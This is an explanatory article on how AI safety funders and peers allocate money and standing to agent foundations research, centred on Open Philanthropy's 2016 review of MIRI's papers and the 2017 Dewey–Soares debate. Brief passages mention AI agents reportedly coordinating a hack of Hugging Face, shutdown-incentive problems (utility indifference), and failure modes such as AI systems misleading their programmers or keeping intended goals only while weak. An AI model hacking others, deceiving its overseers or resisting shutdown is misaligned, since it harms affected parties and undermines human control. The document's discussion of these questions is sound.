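# How the AI safety community funds and credits theoretical research that has no demonstrated practical use

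## What the theory is, who pays for it and who confers standing

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing machine-learning systems. A small group works on agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study how an ideal agent would reason, decide and trust its successors. After more than a decade, nobody has shown that this work has made any AI system safer. Philanthropists still fund it, and some of its researchers have very high standing among their colleagues. The AI safety community has therefore had to allocate money and reputation without practical results to judge by, and its members have argued since at least 2016 about how to do that well.

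### The 2014 agenda and its four topics

The name "agent foundations" comes from a technical report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Four of its six research topics fall under what MIRI called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the search for complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making.

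One topic is how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives data one bit at a time and considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives simpler programs more weight. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This predictor sits outside the world it predicts, but a real AI runs on a chip in a building. Its waste heat warms the room it is measuring, and somebody can switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein asked which hypotheses such an agent should consider, and what "simple" would mean for them. They also raised a related problem about goals. Suppose engineers tell a machine to make diamond, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine then comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to identify the atoms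 in its new model.

Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. An agent that treats its opponent's move as fixed will always defect, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Its copy reasons identically, so both end up with 1. An agent that took into account that both must make the same choice would cooperate, since 3 beats 1. Stating a general rule is harder. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen if the copy runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

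Logical uncertainty is doubt about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone may have the machine's full blueprint and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will take. Standard probability theory cannot represent this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of their beliefs.

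The last of the four topics concerns agents that build or become something smarter than themselves. A parent program cannot check its successor by computing everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the parent does, and the parent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Löb's theorem blocks this argument. It shows that a formal system that can prove "if this sentence is provable in the system, it is true" can also prove the sentence itself. A system that trusted all its own proofs would have to accept this for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 equals 1.

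Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to justify working on such things before anyone has built the machines. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible continuations. No computer can carry out that search, but it explains what a practical chess program is approximating and why its shortcuts work. MIRI wanted a theory that would do the same for intelligence in general. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, and claim only that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people. The chess example makes that claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a bad chess program does no harm and programmers could have learned by trial and error.

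### What "no demonstrated practical use" means

A piece of theory has no demonstrated practical use if nobody can point to an AI system that is safer because someone applied it. Such theory may still turn out to be useful later. Use in other theoretical work does not count as practical use. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a paper on idealised learning agents, cites the 2014 agenda. Theorists evidently still read the agenda, but a citation like this does not change any AI system that people use.

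Theoretical work with no demonstrated practical use can be entirely correct, though critics and defenders alike tend to confuse lack of use with other properties. For example, Soares and Fallenstein report a result by Bárász and colleagues that programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without leaving themselves open to exploitation, if they can read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. The result is correct and came with running code, but no deployed AI system is known to be safer because of it.

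Some unused work is unfinished, and its authors say so. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field, drew a correction to its entry on the group around the researcher Alex Altair. According to the correction, the group had about two full-time people, its output was "mostly exposition", and it aimed to understand the problems through formalization so that others could solve or avoid them. That is a reason to wait before judging the work. A theorem that someone finished ten years ago and nobody has applied since deserves less patience, or at least needs a different justification.

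Outsiders cannot judge some theoretical work. When a funder cannot follow a proof, this mostly reflects the limits of the funder's own knowledge and is very little evidence about the proof. Funders who confuse the two can reject good work because it is difficult, or support empty work because it looks deep.

### The funders and their sums

Most of the money for AI safety comes from private philanthropy, much of it from very few people. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Moskovitz also gave $29 million to the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Jaan Tallinn, previously the fund's only backer, gave $34 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn also fund Lightcone Commons, a new platform that works much like SFF. The sums below cover all kinds of AI safety work and come from the *AI Safety Funder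 Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (estimate) | 2025: Manifund's count from two public grant lists. 2026: the funder's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | $200M (estimate) | 2025: a staff member's post. 2026: a target on a hiring page that Longview later took down |
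| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M | $63.1M | Recommended grants; 2026 covers the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M (estimate) | The platform's forecast for its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | 2025: a programme of 27 projects. 2026: Manifund's guess |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $0.7M or $1.5M | The fund's two public records for 2026 disagree; it closed in August |
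| UK Alignment Project | over £27M in all | – | A pool of government and private money, with no yearly split |
| AI Forge (US government) | – | $1.5M per award (approximate) | The size of one award; the bulletin has no total |

There is some reason to doubt the estimates. The July 2026 edition of the bulletin based its estimate for Longview, which mostly advises large donors, on a running total on the organisation's website. That total had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin doubled the rise to get about $354 million for the year. By November the estimate was $200 million. SFF had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round and ended up recommending more than twice the upper figure.

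Even the solid funding figures depend on what they include. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together, and the funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 includes a wider set of grants, but the public lists behind it also omit some.

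The Long-Term Future Fund is tiny next to these sums, but it mattered to theorists because it made small grants to individuals. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million in 2026, and the old fund sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Most government money goes to other kinds of research. AI Forge, a programme of the US research agencies DARPA and NSF, pays university teams to work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, which are all closer to existing systems than agent foundations is.

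The table doesn't show how much of these totals goes to theory. The funds with a theoretical purpose look small. ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research and accepts people outside universities, does not publish its grant sizes. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on machines that accept correction, another topic from the 2014 agenda. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has paid a further $75,000 in prizes for existing work. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Large funders do sometimes back mathematicians. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

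### The forms that standing takes

Researchers in this community also work for the regard of their peers, which is expressed in several ways. The most public is the vote count on LessWrong, the forum where much of agent foundations appears. Readers vote posts up or down, moderators promote some of them, and users revisit older posts in an annual review. On the forum's *Agent foundations* topic page, a one-minute post from April 2025, arguing that short timelines do not devalue long-horizon research, has 178 points and 24 comments. An 18-minute technical post from the same month, on a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, has 43 points and no comments. Length alone does not explain the gap, because a 56-minute statement of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda reached 144 points. Three posts are a poor sample, but a vote on a technical post is weak evidence that the voter checked the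 mathematics.

Fellowship places are scarcer. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, takes around 100 scholars per cohort and admits 4–7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Some of its scholars do theory. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), on how a person can fail to cooperate with their own future self, came out of a MATS extension under the researcher Richard Ngo. Invitations to speak also confer standing, and often come with other forms of support. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) thanks audiences at ILIAD and ODYSSEY, two alignment gatherings, and Coefficient Giving for funding.

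Endorsement by a respected researcher can be informal, but some funders have made it part of how they choose grants. In a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and 33 received money. Lightcone Commons goes further and gives selected people a budget to grant at their own discretion.

Publication is the form of credit that outsiders recognise most easily. People in the field would call it a legible signal, meaning evidence of quality that one can check without understanding the work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) deals with repeated choices among options whose payoffs are unknown. It cites Kosoy's forum posts alongside a 75-page article from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, so ideas from the forum can reach the ordinary academic literature. Academic referees vouch for the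 proofs and for their interest to other theorists, but they are not asked to judge whether the theorems will ever make an AI safer.

Finally, people read the size of a grant as a judgment of the work. Coefficient Giving encourages this when it writes that "where we have high conviction, we want to bet big from the start", and gives its $160 million for the new alignment organisation Resolution as the example. Grantees also encourage it. The research group FAR.AI put the sum in the title of its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and listed its principal backers in the summary. The problem is that one grant can then serve as evidence for the next, even though the second funder may know no more about the research than the first did.

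### Why the usual checks fail

Funders of the 2014 agenda cannot measure its results the way a funder of vaccines can count infections. The agenda is about machines smarter than people, and funders must decide whether to pay for it long before anyone can see whether its ideas helped. Even if an AI turned out to be safe, that would not prove the theory helped, because the AI might have been safe without it.

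Experiments could in principle give earlier feedback, but Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says he has never felt the need for one. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as an experiment, and current models do not show the behaviour in question. A reader from outside the field disputes this in a reply, pointing out that humans are agents of a sort and so, to some degree, are today's models, which are cheap to test. The commenter asks why anyone should expect a theory of agency that explains nothing about either to hold for the machines that matter. If the theory is only elegant mathematics, the commenter adds, "why should anyone give you any money or status"?

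The commenter's argument is stronger, and events since have supported it. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days, which makes it hard to argue that theorists of agents can learn nothing from such systems. Altair is still right on the narrower point that passing a test on present systems would not show that a theory holds for much stronger ones, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory because they thought testing was insufficient.

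Without results to judge by, people rely on expert opinion, and there are few experts. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda made this shortage likely from the start. They deliberately chose "uncrowded" problems and left out program verification, which they thought was important, because an active community was already working on it. That is a sensible way to pick neglected problems, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the field has the background to referee the answers.

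The people with the expertise to judge this work tend to know each other. The fifteen evaluators that Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November 2026 include Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Richard Ngo, the MATS mentor. They understand the work because they helped to create the field, so even without favouritism they are likely to share its assumptions about which problems matter. A funder can look for more distant judges, who will be freer of those assumptions but will need much longer to understand what they are reading. Open Philanthropy faced that choice in 2016, when it set out to review MIRI's papers.

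## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers from academics outside the field, and it asked its own technical advisers, who already thought about AI risk, to read the same papers. Donors had found MIRI hard to assess, so Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews and a long explanation of its decision. They are detailed enough for readers to check the reviewers' reasoning as well as their conclusions.

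### How the review worked

MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five were on highly reliable agent design, four of them on logical uncertainty and one on computer systems that reason about systems like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a large grant would have paid for more researchers and it wanted to know what a recent hire could contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers on which one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated.

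These choices affected which papers were reviewed. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) reprinted an email he sent as MIRI's executive director before the reviews began. In it he treated two of the logical uncertainty papers as a single result because he found them interesting mainly in combination. He had also put forward a paper on how players in a game can reason about opponents as capable as themselves, and expected outside reviewers to like it best. That paper was not among the final five, possibly because Christiano had co-written earlier work on the same approach.

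Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, who worked on alignment; the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah; and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Only one of them reviewed the paper on self-reference, because hardly anyone had the right background. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on a method called logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. It presented the result in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, who then reviewed it.

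The outside reviewers judged the quality and novelty of the arguments, how hard the results were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers were asked whether the work would reduce the risk from AI, and they also judged how far each paper advanced MIRI's own agenda. This division was sensible, since a professor of learning theory can check a proof without having an opinion about machines smarter than people.

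Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI staff. At the end, he and the advisers met for a day with Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

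### Relevance and progress

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to making AI safe, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. Some thought a solution would be helpful but hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall view of relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

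In the published reviews, one adviser expected engineers to train AI systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were, without ever proving strong claims about them. Another complained that MIRI studied what a reasoner would do eventually, when safety depends on what a real system does after limited thinking. This adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training algorithm's tendency to overestimate how much reward its actions will bring. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected the machine-learning community to do it anyway.

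Soares and the advisers both thought that the builders of the first smarter-than-human systems would probably not understand in any principled way how those systems reasoned. Soares attributed their disagreement to two other beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to make such systems safe without that understanding, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. No theorem in the five papers could settle either point. Relevance was the most important question, but the 2016 documents cover it least because Open Philanthropy promised to publish its detailed reasoning about it later.

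On progress, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view by comparing the total output reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time. The comparison covers only five selected items, which leaned towards work by recent hires, so it is not an estimate of everything MIRI produced with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015.

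Open Philanthropy made one exception, for a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They worked in HOL, a formal logic that computer programs use to check proofs, and built software that partly gets around Löb's theorem, the obstacle to a program trusting its successor. The software lets a system reason about a program that checks proofs about other proof-checking programs, and so on to any chosen depth. Each extra layer requires a slightly stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

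The outside reviewer of this paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and noted that the authors had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because future AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems. The other adviser rated it "fairly typical" of safety proposals, which was the best rating in any of the four published adviser reviews. A funder who used the paper's technical quality to judge its relevance to safety would have been misled.

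### A paper on predicting long calculations

The reviewers were much harder on *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), a paper about logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi, but a sensible person who had seen many earlier digits would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor looked for an algorithm that could learn to make this kind of prediction, using the results of short calculations to predict the results of calculations that are too long to run.

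MIRI's researchers used a framework called online learning. At each step, a learner makes a prediction, for which it can use the predictions of a set of forecasters, and receives a penalty that depends on how wrong it was. Its regret is its total penalty minus that of the best forecaster, and a good method brings the average regret per step towards zero. In MIRI's version, feedback may take longer and longer to arrive, because the learner is predicting the results of increasingly long calculations.

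Long delays in feedback can mislead a learner that follows whichever forecaster has the best record. Suppose one coin flip sets the next 10 outcomes all to 0 or all to 1, another flip sets the 100 after that, and another the next 1,000. The learner sees each batch's outcomes only when the batch is over. The best forecaster predicts 50% every time and loses 0.25 per step under squared error, while a gambler that always predicts 1 loses either 0 or 1 per step. If the coin for the batch of 1,000 comes up 1, the gambler loses nothing on that batch and the 50% forecaster loses 250. The gambler can have lost at most 110 before that, so it now has the better record. The learner then copies the gambler for the next 10,000 steps, with an even chance of being wrong on all of them.

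The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next prediction counts. In the coin example, this means one prediction per flip. The gambler's average loss is then 0.5 per flip, against 0.25 for the cautious forecaster, so the gambler falls behind. EvOp compares each pair of forecasters this way and follows the one whose worst comparison is least bad. The paper's main theorem is that if the collection includes a forecaster whose predictions are the best possible given the evidence so far, EvOp's performance eventually matches that forecaster's.

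"Eventually" can be a very long time. The authors write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." If the outcomes come from running arbitrary computer programs, some of which never finish, the authors' formula sets no limit on the wait. They describe EvOp as impractical and only a first step.

An outside reviewer found a gap in the proof, which treated the comparison of two forecasters as a series of bets. The proof used a standard inequality to limit how much luck could affect the total. For the inequality to apply, luck must average out to zero on each bet, given everything known at the time of that bet. The reviewer noticed that the proof's definitions depended on the length of the series, which depends on outcomes that have not happened yet. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, each toss is fair to a person who has seen only the earlier tosses,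 but a person who knows that the game will last exactly three tosses already knows how all three will land.

The same reviewer objected that the authors had applied a bound for a fixed number of bets to a number that was random, and had left another necessary property unproved. The reviewer suspected that somebody could repair the proof "with considerable effort". Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, wrote a short note confirming that the definitions used only past observations. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor then revised the paper to bound each possible number of bets separately and add the results together, as the reviewer had suggested.

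The reviewer also asked why the authors had ignored "the simplest algorithm of all", the exponentially weighted average, which averages everyone's predictions and gives each forecaster less weight as its losses grow. Soares replied that the coin example was designed to defeat this method. He was right, though the authors had evidently not made this clear to an expert reader. In the figures above, the gambler has nearly all the weight after the batch of 1,000. Making old losses fade does not help, because the latest batch is always the largest. Another outside reviewer doubted that the example justified giving up the usual measure of regret, since the cautious forecaster still does well on average over all possible coin flips.

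Soares had no comparable answer to the complaint that the result was slight, and mostly didn't attempt one. The reviewer who found the gap thought a postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write them up correctly. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two", and Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of that review. An adviser made the more basic criticism that the theorem assumes the collection contains a forecaster that does well on short calculations and equally well on long ones, and that finding such a forecaster is the hard part of the original problem.

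The first outsider thought that assuming unlimited computing power nearly defeated the purpose of studying a problem that arises from limited computing power. Soares answered a similar complaint about the companion paper, "Inductive Coherence". He wrote that the best existing models of ideal reasoning cannot run on any computer, so an algorithm that can run, even if far too slowly, is already progress. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it means the step's value depends on later work.

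Soares valued the paper mainly for the work that followed. "Inductive Coherence" dealt with the logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The online-learning paper dealt with patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of pi. MIRI's researchers found that the simplest method for each task interfered with the other, and their attempts to reconcile the two led them to logical induction. An outsider assessing one paper had little chance of seeing this connection. Soares described MIRI's best results as coming from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", a strategy one would expect to produce easy proofs. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" was less kind about the same habit, calling the authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

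### Whether MIRI could discount a review it had predicted

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy to expect a lukewarm response. Beckstead had asked Soares in advance for his predictions, and invited him to say if the exercise was a waste of time and to propose something better. Soares gave probabilities for each written paper, adding that he had not thought very hard about them. "Optimal Predictors", the fourth paper in the table, was an unfinished draft by Kosoy.

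| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviews: bad / meh / good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | The one outside reviewer called it "an important milestone" |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outsider was much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | One could not confirm the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
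| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Open Philanthropy reported very mixed reviews |

He correctly predicted the general mood and some of the details. He expected people to say that the online-learning paper missed standard simplifications, and an adviser did. But he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it received one. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer thought the problems in the proof were serious enough to leave the main result unestablished.

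Open Philanthropy also reported a stronger claim by MIRI, that reviewers would probably be unimpressed "whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress" unless they had time for much more discussion. If that is true, poor reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95% of the time if it had not. A donor who initially gave progress a 50% chance would still give it a 46% chance after one unimpressed review. Five such reviews would lower the figure to 30% if the reviewers were independent, which people with similar training are not. A single impressed reviewer would raise it from 50% to 80%.

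So a forecast like this makes bad reviews weaker evidence, but they still count, as long as good reviews count heavily in the other direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to ruling that out as well. In an email that Soares reprinted, he argued that progress in AI safety consists mostly of clarifying the problems. His example was the off switch. People joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had turned the joke into a technical problem and proposed a solution called utility indifference, which is meant to give an AI no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because later students would know which mistake to avoid.

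Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually prove useful to have very simple cores. Such an idea might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He compared this with Judea Pearl's causal models, whose central idea is simple although the theorems built on it are difficult. He also wrote that where MIRI's own solutions look hard, its researchers are "flailing around". By that standard, the difficulty reviewers admired in the HOL paper is not particularly promising, and an easy paper that bored them might be more so.

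Yudkowsky is right that some important ideas look obvious afterwards, but so do many unimportant ones, and a reviewer can't tell which are which by how bored he is. Researchers came to respect causal models by using them, and unused theory has not yet passed that test. Yudkowsky explains how good work could get a poor review, but he gives a donor no reason to think that this work was good.

A critic who debated the review in public with MIRI staff argued that it was about as fair as MIRI could have hoped for, since Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. The critic thought that if MIRI could not convince people like them, its research was probably misdirected or not very good. The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and later lost.

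MIRI's best answer is that there was a real misunderstanding, which its staff could identify. Dewey had wanted to know which failures in an AI system each piece of theory would prevent. Soares explained that MIRI did not usually choose problems by working backwards from imagined disasters. Its researchers asked how they would design a safe AI even with a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on whatever they could not do in principle. He admitted that they chose among such problems by mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on. Christiano's view also helps MIRI's case. He had thought about the relevant topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy took this seriously as a possible sign of deeper understanding, though a less charitable reader could attribute it to his past collaboration with MIRI.

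The critic's argument is stronger on the papers themselves, because the outsiders were competent to judge the difficulty and novelty of the results, and Soares accepted much of what they wrote. It is weaker on the agenda as a whole, because the advisers' doubts about relevance rested on their own expectations of how AI would develop, which MIRI's papers could hardly have changed. In any case, a research programme cannot indefinitely excuse bad reviews by saying that it predicted them. Soares seems to have accepted this, since he hoped MIRI's intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

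### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the agent foundations research. Instead it gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget of roughly $2 million. MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve, so it was in no immediate danger either way.

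Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It did not calculate a figure within that range, but chose $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. The amount was also close to what it expected to offer good, but not the very best, academic researchers in the same area. Open Philanthropy added that it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as those researchers' work, and that MIRI's other contributions made up part of the difference.

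Open Philanthropy made a grant at all because of those other contributions. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early, detailed descriptions of the value alignment problem. MIRI had been writing about the problem at length since at least 2001, when few others were. It had also helped other researchers get started, and had given early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy later funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Open Philanthropy expected more useful side effects like these but could not say what they would be.

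Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI could help build the field by bringing more careful technical people into AI safety, mostly without taking them from places where they might do more good, such as leading AI companies. MIRI's staff were unusually pessimistic about how hard safety would be, and Open Philanthropy wanted somebody in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong. More practically, MIRI could use new money at once, it shared the funder's values, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy thought they had earned a "participation grant" for that time, though not the full sum, and it expected to ask for more of their time.

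Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own verdict, and this also counted in MIRI's favour. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research and few other funders were likely to pay for it, so a refusal could have done real damage if the reviewers had underrated it. Some MIRI staff had also begun work on a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, which the reviewers had not assessed because so little of it existed.

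Some of these reasons are better than others. Paying for work done in 2001 rewards people who took up a neglected problem early and may encourage others to do the same, but this reason gives no evidence about what further funding will achieve. Open Philanthropy also saw a risk to field-building. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it worried that this would happen again. Open Philanthropy's wish to hedge against its own mistakes is a more convincing reason, because it would have applied even if MIRI had no history.

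The grant could easily be interpreted in more than one way. MIRI (2016) announced it as its largest grant to date, awarded "to study the questions outlined in" its two research agendas. MIRI hoped that this money, a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson and continued support from others would allow it to double its research team again. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the public record kept by Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists the same money as general support, which MIRI could spend as it liked, and mentions Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about the research. A reader of MIRI's announcement would have taken the grant as a vote of confidence in the theory, although Open Philanthropy had been careful not to endorse it.

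Other donors may have noticed Open Philanthropy's reservations more than its grant. MIRI had expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy. Late in its autumn fundraiser it had about $1.02 million, and its staff wondered whether people were holding back because they now expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or because they took the grant as a hint to give less. Nobody established the cause. A funder that limits a grant partly to send a message risks discouraging some of the donations the grant was meant to supplement.

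Open Philanthropy said a renewal after one year was very likely, and planned a deeper reassessment after two. By then it wanted impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, some new kind of benefit, or a stronger case for the theory, one that outsiders could evaluate more easily. It increased its support before the two years were up, recommending $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

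## The 2017 reassessment and the larger grants that followed

Open Philanthropy had promised in 2016 to explain later why it doubted that MIRI's theory would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety research, set out his own reasons in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). MIRI staff, colleagues and advisers had disagreed with parts of the draft, and he thought it very likely that some of it was wrong. He posted it anyway on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. He wanted to state his views definitely so that others could answer them, and Soares and many other people did.

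### The basic case for HRAD

Dewey's hundred hours with the agenda had produced several detailed arguments for HRAD, but he and his colleagues did not find them persuasive or even very understandable. He fell back on a simpler one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
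3. Even minor mistakes in an advanced AI's design are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such an account will therefore probably cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid one is to develop the account.

Dewey accepted the first premise. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI described, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nothing gave them confidence in how it worked. He accepted only part of the third premise, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether HRAD would ever supply the account that designers needed.

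In the comments, Soares called this a decent summary but reworded the third premise. He thought designers could make many early mistakes that looked small but would leave a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can write past the end of the available memory, and this is still a major source of security holes. The example shows that a small early choice can be very hard to undo. It gives weaker support for HRAD, because the designers of C could have stored the length without any new theory, and programmers learned from experience how bad the choice was.

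Soares expected most flawed AI systems either not to work or to be so obviously misaligned that nobody would want to deploy them. He did not think an AI's code had to be free of bugs, or that a serious flaw would usually end in catastrophe. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reason was that it could not build advanced AI at all, or that it could see its system was misaligned but could not fix it in time. This argument is more believable than one in which any mistake is catastrophic, and it implies that theory is valuable mainly because a team can have it ready before it is needed.

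Soares and Dewey had more trouble agreeing on what the theory was meant to prevent. Dewey had described it as protection against problems that nobody has thought of. Soares put less weight on unforeseen problems, and wrote that MIRI often had foreseeable kinds of failure in mind and chose basic research problems that would help with many of them at once. For example, any AI that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about the results of calculations it has not finished, so its designers should understand this uncertainty whichever failures they want to prevent. This confused Dewey, who had understood that MIRI did not choose problems by thinking about failures, and he asked for examples. In a further reply, MIRI's side mentioned systems that seek out extreme solutions, goals that match the designers' intentions only while a system is weak, and incentives to mislead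 programmers, and added that there is usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure.

If MIRI was right about this, a theorem could be very valuable without preventing any particular failure. But in that case Dewey had no obvious way to check whether a theorem was valuable at all, and MIRI did not suggest one in the exchange.

### Whether the theory would apply to real AI

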